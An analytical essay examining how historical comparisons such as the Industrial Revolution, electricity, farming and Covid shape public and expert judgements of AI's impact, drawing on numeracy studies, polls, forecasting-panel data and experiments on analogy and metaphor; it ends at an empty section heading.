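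The ten-minute exercise changed how the students judged political news. Before it, they had rated the impact of spending cuts, such as a $58 billion cut to a $1.33 trillion deficit, or a little over 4%. Among students who made large errors on the number line, 30% called a cut of about this size "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10% of the more accurate students. Students who did the exercise then lowered their ratings by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect, and their ratings were still lower eight weeks later. A comparison group that watched an unrelated video hardly changed its ratings.

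The comparison group also got better at the number line just by repeating the task, and its improvement did not differ significantly from the other group's. So those students learned where a million goes on the line but didn't apply that knowledge to budgets. The experiment was small, and no rating of a 4% cut is objectively correct, but the results suggest that people can know a proportion and still not use it when they judge whether something is a big deal.

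Readers can easily make the same mistake with a list of historical reference points as with the list of number words. Silver defines a 9 on his Technological Richter Scale, such as farming, as a tenth as large as a 10, but a reader who treats the levels as even steps will think it is about halfway between an 8 and a 10.

### Dinosaurs in the right order

To grasp comparisons with the more distant reference points, people also need a sense of very long periods. According to research reviewed in *Dealing with Big Numbers* (Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley, 2016), most students can put the major events of the Earth's history in order but don't understand how much time separates them. Most high-school students think dinosaurs appeared much earlier than they did, and students tend to think life began much later than it did. Estimates of both dates can vary by more than two billion years.

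Teachers may not do much better. *Role of Linear Representation of Large Magnitudes on Understanding and Estimation* (Resnick, 2013) describes research in which working science teachers divided everything from the Big Bang to the present into three ages: extremely ancient, moderately ancient and less ancient. Resnick, a psychologist, thinks that people who don't know an exact date guess from the boundaries of a broader category. If that category is "really long ago", the guess can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

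In the 2016 experiment, Resnick and two colleagues tried to give 80 students better categories by starting from their own lives. Each student who used the method made ten one-metre time lines. The first covered about 20 years of personal history, the second a human lifespan, and the third American history. Later ones covered recorded history, human evolution and eventually the 4.6 billion years since the Earth formed. On every new line, the students worked out and marked where each earlier line would begin. A period that had just filled a metre might shrink to ten centimetres, and then to one. The control students spent the same 45 minutes ordering the same ten periods with slips of paper, much as an ordinary class might.

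Every student then had a second session, on distances in space, using one of the two methods, which made four groups of 20. At the end, the students marked when life appeared, when dinosaurs appeared and disappeared, and when humans appeared on a line representing the Earth's history. Students who had used the nested lines in both sessions were more accurate than those who had only put slips in order, but students who had used the nested lines only for time were not significantly better. No group did better than the others on multiple-choice questions about the subject, and having taken a geoscience course made no difference either.

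With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two other studies had better results. In *Examining the representation and understanding of large magnitudes*, Resnick, Shipley and colleagues had half of a geology class use the nested lines, and those students judged relative durations more accurately afterwards. Resnick's dissertation also reports success with a different method, in which geology students placed events on a time line during lectures and then saw the correct positions. People can evidently learn deep time with practice and correction, which they don't get when a speaker mentions the origin of humans in passing.

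The list of time lines also has a gap that matters for AI comparisons. Most of the ten lines are between one and eleven times as long as the one before, but the line for human evolution, at 6 million years, is more than a thousand times as long as the one for recorded history, at 5,512 years. The start of farming, the first regular use of hearths and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* all fall between those two lengths. If a metre represents the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, farming begins two millimetres from the end, and the period since 1760 is narrower than a human hair.

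These studies are only indirect evidence about reference points, because knowing how long ago an event happened is different from knowing how much it changed. A student who misplaces the dinosaurs by a billion years may still know that their extinction was a catastrophe. The length of time matters more when speakers use past events to convey speed. Urban's story of the time traveller who dies of shock depends on readers feeling that 12,000 years is far longer than 250, and that 100,000 is far longer again. Readers who think of all three simply as "long ago" will miss the acceleration, even if they enjoy the story.

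### About one for every American

Simple comparisons with something familiar can help people a great deal. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (2016), Pablo Barrio, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman tested what they call perspectives, short sentences that put a figure from a news article in context. For example, a reader who learns that Americans own about 300 million guns might also read that this is about one per person. Online workers wrote the sentences, using ranks, ratios and changes of unit.

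The three researchers then ran randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people. Readers who saw the added sentences were better at remembering figures they had read, estimating ones they hadn't seen, and spotting altered ones. In 2018, Hofman and Goldstein published a follow-up with Christopher Riederer, with examples such as 695,000 square kilometres being about the size of Texas. In that study, the benefits lasted at least six weeks.

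These sentences work partly because readers already know what the figure is compared with, and partly because the comparison is exact enough to use. Readers can work out the original figure from "one for every person" if they know the population, and they can notice if a newspaper prints 30 million by mistake. They can't recover a figure from "AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution" or notice an error in it.

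A speaker could turn a historical change into a perspective of this kind. For example, Nordhaus estimated how long people had to work for an hour of light, which anyone who has worked for wages can understand. The effect of farming is harder to convert, because farming mainly multiplied the number of people, and no listener has lived in a world of only 5 million people.

Barrio and colleagues measured comprehension and memory, and their results don't show that readers cared more about guns after learning that there was one for every American. People can understand a number better without changing their opinions, as happened with the students who improved at the number line but didn't change their minds about budgets.

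### The events people think of first

Surveys about history give some idea of which reference points people have in mind. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist James Liu and colleagues asked students in six Asian and six Western countries or territories to name the most important events in world history. The answers were surprisingly alike. Students named mostly recent events, and most of these concerned war or politics. The two world wars dominated the lists, and Hitler dominated the answers to a similar question about influential people. Liu and colleagues concluded that the students under-represented economics and science.

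The wording of the question may have influenced the answers a little. "Event" suggests something with a date, and nobody can date the rise of farming to within a thousand years. An open question also measures what comes to mind first, so a student who wrote down the Second World War might agree, after some thought, that farming changed more. Students are also not typical of the public, though they probably know more history than most people.

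Still, this contrasts sharply with Muehlhauser's charts, where the world wars barely show. The events that people know best are poor measures of long-run change, so a speaker who wants to convey its size has to choose between an event that is big enough and one that is vivid to the audience.

### Which reference points can do the job?

So a reference point seems to help when the listener already has a sense of its size. Electricity is probably one example, because anyone who has sat through a long power cut knows some of what it does and can imagine losing the rest. The internet is another for people old enough to remember life without it.

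Most people who went to school in a rich country have heard of the Industrial Revolution, but they are likely to remember steam engines, mills and child labour rather than the long rise in living standards that followed. They may therefore picture the period clearly without grasping the size of the change. Adding a figure or two would help more than choosing an older event.

Few people have any sense of how much farming changed human life. They have never lived in a world without it, and neither has anyone they have met or read. They may know that it came before cities and writing, but like the students with dinosaurs, they know only the order of events. The split between humans and chimpanzees is even more distant, but people can still see both outcomes. A visitor to a zoo can look at a chimpanzee behind glass and understand which species ended up in charge. This may be why writers on AI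 so often use apes to convey a loss of control. The comparison works even for readers who have no sense of how long six million years is.

These judgments are inferences, but they are easy to test. Researchers could tell separate groups that AI will be as big as electricity, the Industrial Revolution, farming or the origin of humans, then ask each group what it expects for incomes, jobs or lifespans. If the answers were nearly equal, like the payments for birds, the older reference points would add very little to people's sense of the size of the change.

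### The weeks before Covid-19

In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared AI with the start of the Covid pandemic, only six years earlier. In his essay *Something Big Is Happening*, he asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus and most thought the worry was overblown. Within weeks, offices and schools had closed. Shumer thought AI had reached a similar moment and would be much bigger than Covid. The essay drew tens of millions of views.

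As a familiar example, this is an excellent choice. Nearly every adult reader remembers those weeks, perhaps from cancelling a holiday, and knows how it feels when ordinary life changes faster than anyone planned for. A comparison with the start of farming 12,000 years ago can't produce that feeling and may leave readers indifferent.

But the comparison conveys timing much better than size. Covid caused enormous suffering, yet world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and had recovered by the end of the following year, so the pandemic is only a small dip on a chart of the last two centuries. "Much bigger than Covid" could describe anything from a bad recession to the end of the human era. The comparison is mainly about experts seeing something coming while the public carries on as usual. It holds only if AI spreads through society somewhat as an infection does, doubling every few days without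 being slowed by the need to retrain staff or rearrange factories. Some uses of AI may spread that way, but people's memory of lockdown isn't evidence that they will.

The analogy also relies on hindsight. Everyone knows what followed February 2020, so a reader who accepts that the present resembles it has already accepted that something huge is about to happen. But at the time, the weeks before a disaster look much like the weeks before a false alarm. In the spring of 2009, some people gave equally urgent warnings about swine flu, which killed far fewer people than they feared.

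The number of views doesn't show whether the essay helped people understand AI. On X, where Shumer posted it, a view means the post appeared on someone's screen. Some of those people read to the end, some scrolled past, and some shared it to disagree. To find out what readers learned, researchers would have to show the essay to one group and not to another, as Barrio and colleagues did with news figures, then ask both groups how large a change they expect and by when.

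## How big do the public and experts expect AI to be when past technologies are the yardstick?

Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI will be bigger than the internet or the telephone, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts how likely it is to match electricity or farming. In June 2025, most American adults told Gallup that AI would change society more than the internet had. But members of the public who rated AI on a scale of past technologies that summer gave answers closest to the level of social media. Experts expect more than the public does, and their average forecast puts AI about level with electricity, though that average poorly reflects what their own probabilities imply.

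### One technology at a time

Gallup polled American adults from 2 to 15 June 2025, according to Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025). Majorities thought AI would have a greater impact on society than each of five other technologies. Gallup's *AI*, the report on the poll, gives the share who thought so as 66% for robotics, 59% for the smartphone, 57% for the computer, 56% for the internet and 52% for the telephone when it was introduced.

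The last of these is ambiguous. Twenty-five years after its invention, the telephone had reached fewer than 2% of Americans, so its early impact should be the easiest on the list to exceed. Yet fewer people rated AI above the telephone than above anything else on the list. Most respondents were probably thinking of the telephone's eventual impact.

The answers also barely depend on the technology. The results for the smartphone and the telephone differ by only seven percentage points, somewhat like the shoppers in Atlanta who offered nearly the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Many respondents may have felt that AI is going to be very big and said so five times, while others may have considered each case and concluded that AI would surpass them all. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

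Comparing AI with the computer is odd because AI runs on computers. If an invention gets credit for everything it makes possible, AI can't be bigger than the computer, and the 57% are wrong by definition. They presumably meant that AI will change life more than computers did without it, which is a reasonable view but doesn't quite answer the question they were asked.

Gallup found that opinions about AI's impact varied little with age. That is surprising if first-hand memory makes a reference point more useful, since 70-year-olds, unlike 20-year-olds, remember life before the internet. But age groups differ in many other ways, any of which could have hidden an effect of memory.

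### A lower answer on Silver's scale

In the same summer, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and members of the public to rate AI on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Murphy and colleagues report that the public's answers about AI's impact by the end of 2040 came closest to "technology of the decade", the level of social media. On average, the public gave AI a 43% chance of reaching level 8, the level of electricity, or higher.

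Silver puts the internet at level 8 too, so anyone who agrees with that rating and expects AI to surpass the internet must expect AI to reach at least level 8. Yet 56% of Gallup's respondents expected AI to surpass the internet. Both results can be true because Gallup counted the people who chose AI, while the institute averaged people's probabilities. Suppose 56% of people think AI has a 60% chance of surpassing the internet, and the rest give it 20%. A majority would then choose AI in Gallup's question, but the average probability would be only 42%.

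The question format may also matter. Gallup's respondents could choose AI each time without deciding where it belongs overall. The panel had to spread 100% across several levels, with electricity, farming and the rise of humans as reminders of how big a change can be.

The deadline may also explain some of the difference. The institute asked about 2040, while Gallup's report mentions no date, so someone who expects AI to overtake the internet in 2050 could have given both answers. The public members of the panel are also unusually willing to fill in long surveys, and may differ from Gallup's respondents in other ways.

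These explanations are untested. A pollster could check the effects of format and deadline by randomly assigning people in one sample to the pairs or the scale, and including a deadline in the question for half of each group.

### "A new industrial revolution"

A newer poll seems to show much higher expectations. HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026, and 71% said they believed AI was the start of a new industrial revolution (Barrab, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Build American AI, an offshoot of a political fund that supports the technology industry, commissioned the poll (Idaho Business Review, *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns*, 2026).

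A year earlier, the public members of the forecasting panel saw, on average, only a 22% chance that AI would have at least as much impact by 2040 as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 71% is a share of voters rather than an average probability, and a revolution that has merely started has no deadline. Even so, it is unlikely that all of those voters were comparing the size of AI's impact with that of the Industrial Revolution. People have heard about a "fourth industrial revolution" for a decade, usually in connection with something far smaller than the first, and they often agree with a statement when a pollster offers it to them. The poll is therefore better evidence that the phrase is popular than that voters expect AI to have that much impact.

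Other recent polls don't compare AI with past technologies. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports on interviews with 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March 2026. Of these, 53% thought AI would change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. "A lot" could describe the effect of the microwave or of the steam engine, so the 53% is hard to interpret, but the rise suggests that expectations have grown.

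Those expectations don't seem to come mainly from personal experience. Only 12% of the same voters found AI very useful in their daily lives, so at least 41% expect it to change life a lot without finding it very useful themselves. Expecting more from AI also doesn't mean liking it more. Gallup (2026) found in its separate survey with Bentley University that Americans' views of AI had become less positive that year, after improving for two years.

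Ipsos compared AI with other current innovations after the podcaster Scott Galloway predicted that GLP-1 drugs, the new weight-loss medicines, would eventually affect society more. In the resulting report, *Americans think AI is already having a profound effect on society*, AI ranks first, with cybersecurity and advanced mobile phones close behind and the drugs well below. No demographic group ranked the drugs above AI. Because the ranking covers only innovations from one decade, it doesn't show where AI stands on a historical scale. AI's narrow lead over mobile phones is also a reason not to read too much into first place.

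### The panel's forecasts for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. It also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. The institute asked all three groups to divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 of Silver's scale. Its examples included electricity for level 8, farming and the Industrial Revolution for level 9, and the rise of humans for level 10.

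In the summer of 2025, experts gave level 8 or higher an average probability of 63%, 20 points more than the public did. They gave level 9 or higher an average of 32%.

The institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts now gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes 70% for level 8 or higher. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute also published the average level that each group expected:

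| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the same 264 people both times, so the rise isn't due to new members with higher expectations. The rise is also larger than it looks. If each level is ten times as large as the one below, an increase of 0.20 multiplies the size by about 1.6, and 0.39 multiplies it by about 2.5. On the same assumption, the gap between experts and the public grew from a factor of roughly five to between six and seven.

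The share of experts who considered level 8 the likeliest also rose, from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Each level represents a tenfold difference in impact, so the 11% who moved down cut their estimates by a factor of more than ten within nine months. Some of them may have learned something, but many were probably unsure how to use the scale and would have given a different answer a week later.

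### What an average of 8 hides

Experts' average level of 8.06 roughly reflects the outcome they think most likely, which is that AI will be about as big as electricity. The average size they expect is much larger, because a level 10 outcome would be a hundred times as big as a level 8 outcome.

The table shows the result, calculated from the experts' probabilities in 2026. The institute did not do this calculation. The calculation uses Silver's rule that each level is ten times the last, and gives a technology at level 8 a value of 1.

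| Level | Probability | Size | Probability × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 at most | 0.03 at most |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 |
| Total | 100% | | About 13.8 |

Level 10 accounts for 11 of the 13.8 units of expected size, or about 80%, although experts give it only about one chance in nine. Level 8, the most likely outcome, accounts for less than 3%. An expected size of 13.8 corresponds to about 9.1 on Silver's scale, so the average level understates the expected size by a factor of about twelve.

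This happens because averaging levels means averaging exponents. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to end up at level 6, with the video recorder, or level 10, with the rise of humans, has an average level of 8, the same as electricity. But this person expects AI to be either much smaller or much bigger than electricity, and its expected size is 50 times that of a level 8 technology.

The total depends heavily on the 11% given to level 10, which is an imprecise figure. If half of it moved to level 8, the average level would fall by only 0.11, but the expected size would fall by about 40%. People who have to divide 100% among six options also tend to give something to each, and a person with no opinion who divided it evenly would put 17% on level 10. Across the panel's early questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total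 variation in their forecasts, so the 11% average may well combine a few people who think level 10 is likely with many who practically rule it out.

Panelists may also have had smaller steps in mind than Silver's tenfold ones, because the panel's question described the scale only as "roughly logarithmic". If each level is three times the last, level 10 supplies a little under half of the expected size, which is still far more than 11% but would no longer dominate the total.

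Whether the average level or the expected size is more useful depends on the purpose. A school deciding what to teach next year can reasonably plan for the most likely outcome. But a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for AI should care a great deal about a one-in-nine chance of something comparable to the rise of humans, even if it doesn't expect that to happen.

The calculation doesn't cover whether the change would be good or bad. Other answers from the panel suggest that most experts don't equate level 10 with disaster. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both figures are well below 11%, despite the later date. The comparison is rough, because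 those are medians and the 11% is an average that a few pessimists could have raised. It also doesn't rule out bad outcomes that kill fewer people, such as a loss of human control.

### Why forecasters disagree

Many of the panelists who gave high ratings in 2025 argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it will surpass human intelligence and help to improve itself. One based a level 9 forecast on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which the panelist said helped to bring in capitalism because capitalism suited that kind of change. The panelist reasoned that a technology that replaces most human labour might also force societies to adopt a new economic system.

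Panelists with low ratings mostly expected AI to run into bottlenecks. One compared this to shipping, where a surge in world trade would make any obstruction in the Suez or Panama Canal much more expensive. In the same way, AI could speed up much of the economy but be held back by the parts it can't speed up. There may be thousands of such obstacles that nobody has noticed yet. Another panelist pointed to how long earlier technologies took. The integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, computers took about 25, and the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. The end of 2040 is 18 years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so AI would have its effect by then if it took as long as the integrated circuit, but not if it took as long as computers or the internet.

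Panelists disagreed even about where AI already stood on the scale. Low forecasters often put the AI of 2025 at level 5 or 6 and considered it an extension of the internet. Many high forecasters thought it had reached level 7, and some argued for level 8 in advanced economies, because AI was affecting geopolitics, energy planning, education and medical research. Levels 5 and 8 differ by a factor of a thousand. Since panelists differed this much about the same technology in the same year, a good part of their disagreement about 2040 may be about how to apply the scale rather than what AI will do.

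### Events since the forecasts

The most recent of these forecasts on Silver's scale dates from spring 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In 2025, the institute also asked the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One panelist, a mathematician, wrote that the AI of the time seemed incapable of such creative work. Another thought the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was especially well suited to AI, and AI played a part in proving it in November 2026.

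The panel's forecasts were a little less wrong than this suggests. The question counts a solution only if the Clay Institute reports it and a majority of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. Many panelists gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 because the Clay Institute can't award a prize until at least two years after publication. A 10% forecast can also be reasonable even if the event happens.

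In spring 2026, the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the progress that experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey ended.

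If the institute asked the panel to rate AI on Silver's scale again now, the ratings would probably be higher. It is less clear how much higher they *should* be, since the scale measures effects on society, and a proof about prime numbers has very little effect on most people's lives. Both surprises count strongly against panelists who doubted what AI would be able to do, but much less against those who expected AI to become very capable and then run into obstacles that limited its effect on society.

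## Do historical comparisons change what people believe about AI or want done about it?

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and urged policymakers to act now. Two months later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*. The signatories used the comparison to argue for new institutions, while Trump used almost the same one to argue against regulation.

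Agreeing on the size of a change therefore doesn't settle what to do about it. A comparison might still influence people, perhaps by getting their attention or reminding them of a particular picture of the past. Psychologists have tested whether comparisons have this kind of influence using wars and crime, but apparently nobody has compared AI to different past events and measured whether people respond differently.

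### One revolution, several lessons

Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first to sign the economists' statement. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's four organizers, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that the matter is urgent because societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Wright (2026), in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, wrote that people in Silicon Valley who make the comparison usually leave out the sharper inequality, mechanised warfare and atmospheric carbon that factories and locomotives also brought.

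John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, used the same history to argue against the signatories. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), he was glad no self-appointed policymaker had decided to steer the steam engine, and he said the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. But governments did intervene in steam power. The British Parliament extended James Watt's patent in 1775, and the US Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852 because boilers kept exploding.

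Those safety laws came after people had died. That sequence fits Cochrane's view that governments shouldn't act before they know what they are doing, but Korinek expects AI to leave no time for learning that way. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and how well governments can plan, so neither would have much reason to change his mind if he learned that the Industrial Revolution was twice as big as he had thought.

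Sam Altman of OpenAI used the Industrial Revolution as an example of what to avoid when he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI could be like "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, replied in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* (2026) that Altman had it backward. He pointed out that about one English child in three died before the age of five around 1800, compared with about one in 200 today. He wrote that the Renaissance produced great art for rich patrons, but that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475.

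Koopman's figures are a fair answer to the claim that industry made life worse in the long run. But Altman was talking about upheaval, and most of the gains Koopman lists came well after the upheaval began. Koopman's heroes, the Wright brothers, flew more than sixty years after the usual end date of the Industrial Revolution. The builder's wages are also weak evidence against the Renaissance, because English wages were falling as the population recovered from the plague, regardless of how patrons spent their money. The two men mostly disagree about which part of the history to emphasize. People who focus on the hand weavers of the 1820s will want protection for workers, while those who focus on child mortality since 1800 will want nothing to slow the technology down.

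Altman has used historical comparisons in more than one way. In the spring of 2025 he predicted on Twitter that AI would be more like the Renaissance than the Industrial Revolution, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just leveled up*. That summer he used history to reassure people about jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected some kinds of work to disappear and others to appear, as in "most of history", and that he joked he was still waiting for the four-hour working week the Industrial Revolution had promised. By September 2026 he was presenting the Renaissance as an outcome that governments had to choose rather than as a prediction.

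Schlott (2026) finds reassurance in the whole history of technology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary the libertarian Cato Institute published in November, argues that technology has made lives better and that history is a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented. A month earlier, Brianna Rosen of Oxford, who considers past revolutions a poor guide to AI, had called for stronger oversight. According to Cybernews, she said that governments have little insight into the most advanced models and too few technical staff to supervise them.

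Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue in *AI is (not) the new* that broad comparisons convey that a change is large without specifying which property of the technology the speaker has in mind. This is how one event can support so many positions. A comparison with the printing press could be about how widely information spreads, established experts losing authority, or the speed of cultural change, and each suggests a different policy.

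Qadri and colleagues also separate a technology's structural consequences, which follow from how it works, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. A printing press necessarily makes thousands of identical copies, so printing ended the errors scribes made when copying books by hand. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also took movements to translate the Bible and local princes willing to protect reformers. Similarly, burning fuel was a structural consequence of using steam engines, while putting children to work beside them was a choice. Altman and Koopman both describe contingent consequences, so each needs to say why AI would repeat the ones he chose.

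### Wars, beasts and viruses

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich published a classic experiment on historical analogy in 1981. He asked students taking a course on international conflict at Stanford to advise on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. The students read the same basic story, but with different incidental details. In one version refugees fled in railway boxcars, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and the feared invasion was a "Blitzkrieg". In another the refugees fled in small boats, the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, and the invasion was a "Quickstrike". (Rusk was the US secretary of state for much of the Vietnam War.)

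Students who read the version with details echoing the Second World War recommended a more forceful response than those who read the version echoing Vietnam, even though none of these details has any bearing on whether the United States should send troops. This is apparently because Americans commonly learn from the years before the Second World War that giving in to dictators is a mistake, and from Vietnam that intervening can be a mistake too.

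The result suggests that a past event can influence the advice people give through the lesson they associate with it, even if nobody argues that the situations are alike. But people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution do so openly, which gives listeners a chance to object. People also draw different lessons from industrialisation, so a reminder of it could make one listener think of unions and factory laws and another think of cheap clothes.

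In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested metaphors rather than historical events. Their participants read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast ravaging the city and others that it was a virus, and both groups then read the same statistics. In one experiment, 71% of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. Most of the rest proposed social reforms, such as improving schools and reducing poverty. When asked what had influenced them, most participants cited the statistics and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

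A difference of 17 percentage points from a single word would be very large, and other researchers had trouble replicating it. Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments in 2014. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked people which policies they preferred before they read anything. Reading about rising crime made people more supportive of enforcement, but whether the report called crime a beast or a virus made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments that did find an effect, after updating their materials to reflect changes in how people thought about crime policy.

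A 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on political metaphors, by Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis, found small effects on average. The effects depended partly on whether the metaphor appeared only in a few words or ran through the reasoning of the whole message. The 17-point result therefore looks unusually strong, and there is little reason to expect a passing mention of steam engines to move opinion on AI nearly as much.

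A small average effect could hide larger effects in opposite directions. Suppose mentioning the Industrial Revolution raises support for AI regulation by ten points among the half of an audience who associate it with child labour, and lowers support by ten points among the half who associate it with rising prosperity. The average change would be zero. Researchers can predict which way the beast and virus metaphors should move people because each suggests one obvious response. To make a similar prediction about the Industrial Revolution, they would first have to ask what each person associates with it.

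### What the public thinks AI is like

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month, for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. After removing some answers that people seemed to have written with ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors, most of which they sorted into 20 groups. The comparisons included a tool, a library, a teacher, a friend and a thief.

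The researchers also used language models to score each metaphor for how human-like, warm and competent it made AI seem. Over the period, the scores for human-likeness rose 34% and those for warmth rose 41%. The scores and groups together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. Comparisons with a god, a brain or a thief were especially informative, and people who chose "thief" trusted AI less.

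That doesn't show that metaphors *cause* trust. An illustrator who believes that AI companies copied her work would distrust AI even if she never called it a thief. Cheng and colleagues also overstate the result of the crime experiments, writing that the virus metaphor led people to prefer rehabilitation over punishment, when a majority still preferred enforcement. People were answering a question about how AI works, which invites them to name a thing rather than an event, so their answers can't show how often Americans think of the Industrial Revolution when they think about AI. The answers do show that people already have their own images of AI, so a speaker who compares AI with electricity will have some listeners who already think of AI as a friend.

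Gallup came closer to the historical question in its June 2025 poll. 49% of Americans said that AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and another 49% said that it is very different from earlier advances and threatens to harm people and society. The two options closely resemble Schlott and Rosen's arguments.

But the question combines novelty with danger, so it has no good answer for someone who expects AI to outdo every earlier invention and cure most diseases, or for someone who thinks AI is just another machine for making workers poorer. Some of the 49% who chose the first option, which placed AI in a long line of inventions, must also have expected its effects to be more than ordinary. In the same poll, 56% expected AI to have more impact than the internet, so at least 5% of Americans must have held both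 views.

People's views differed far more by experience with AI than by age or gender. Gallup found that 71% of people who used generative AI every day considered it the latest in a long line of technologies, compared with 35% of those who never used it. The gap was smaller for virtual assistants such as Siri (27 points) and smart devices (about 20 points). Gallup suggested that acceptance may grow as more people use AI.

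That would follow if using a chatbot makes it seem ordinary, but people who consider AI a threat may simply avoid it. In the same poll, 64% said they planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. Gallup's suggestion also gets little support from its later survey with Bentley University, which found Americans less positive about AI in 2026, when use was presumably still growing. Following the same people over time would show whether their views changed after they started using AI.

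### Analogies in courts and parliaments

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how metaphors affect technology policy. Most describe what AI is or what people do with it, comparing it to things such as a brain, an alien, a slave or a judge. Only a few name past technologies or events, including electricity, fire, the internal combustion engine and a "fourth industrial revolution".

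Maas argues that metaphors matter from the first research on a technology to the final court case. Early debates about nanotechnology, for example, drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops. In the early 1950s, Soviet propaganda attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the field's comparison of people with machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as aids to human thought rather than as machines that could think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

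Unlike the experiments on Stanford students, these histories involve real decisions, but they have no comparison group. The Soviet campaign was anti-American, so the metaphor may have been mostly an excuse, and officials might have held back the field even if nobody had compared a person with a machine.

Analogies seem most powerful in court, where judges often have to apply existing law to a new technology. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the systems sophisticated collage tools, which would mean the output contains pieces of their work. Their opponents have compared such a system to an inspector who measures every artwork and keeps only the measurements. A judge who accepts either analogy has already decided much of the case. Judges don't have to rule on whether AI is as important as the rise of farming, so comparisons of size affect the law less directly. They are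 more likely to influence whether politicians take up the subject.

Finola Finn, a historian at the University of Luxembourg, studied how people in Britain compare AI with the past, from *Guardian* articles to arguments on Reddit. They liken AI to the Industrial Revolution and the printing press, and also make smaller comparisons, such as ChatGPT with the calculator and image generators with the camera. In *False Parallels* (2025), Finn argues that some speakers use these analogies to call for caution, but people frequently use them to make adopting AI seem normal. She names OpenAI's chief technology officer and Microsoft's president among the industry leaders who have used history both to play down AI's disruption and to present change as inevitable.

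This resembles the reassurance that Simos and colleagues found in newspapers and science magazines from the 2010s. Finn wants historians to offer better comparisons, with more attention to who holds power over a technology, instead of dismissing the habit of making them. But she studies what speakers are trying to do, and readers may not be persuaded. According to Gallup's figures, about half of Americans had already rejected the idea that AI is just the next invention.

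### Does a bigger danger crowd out smaller ones?

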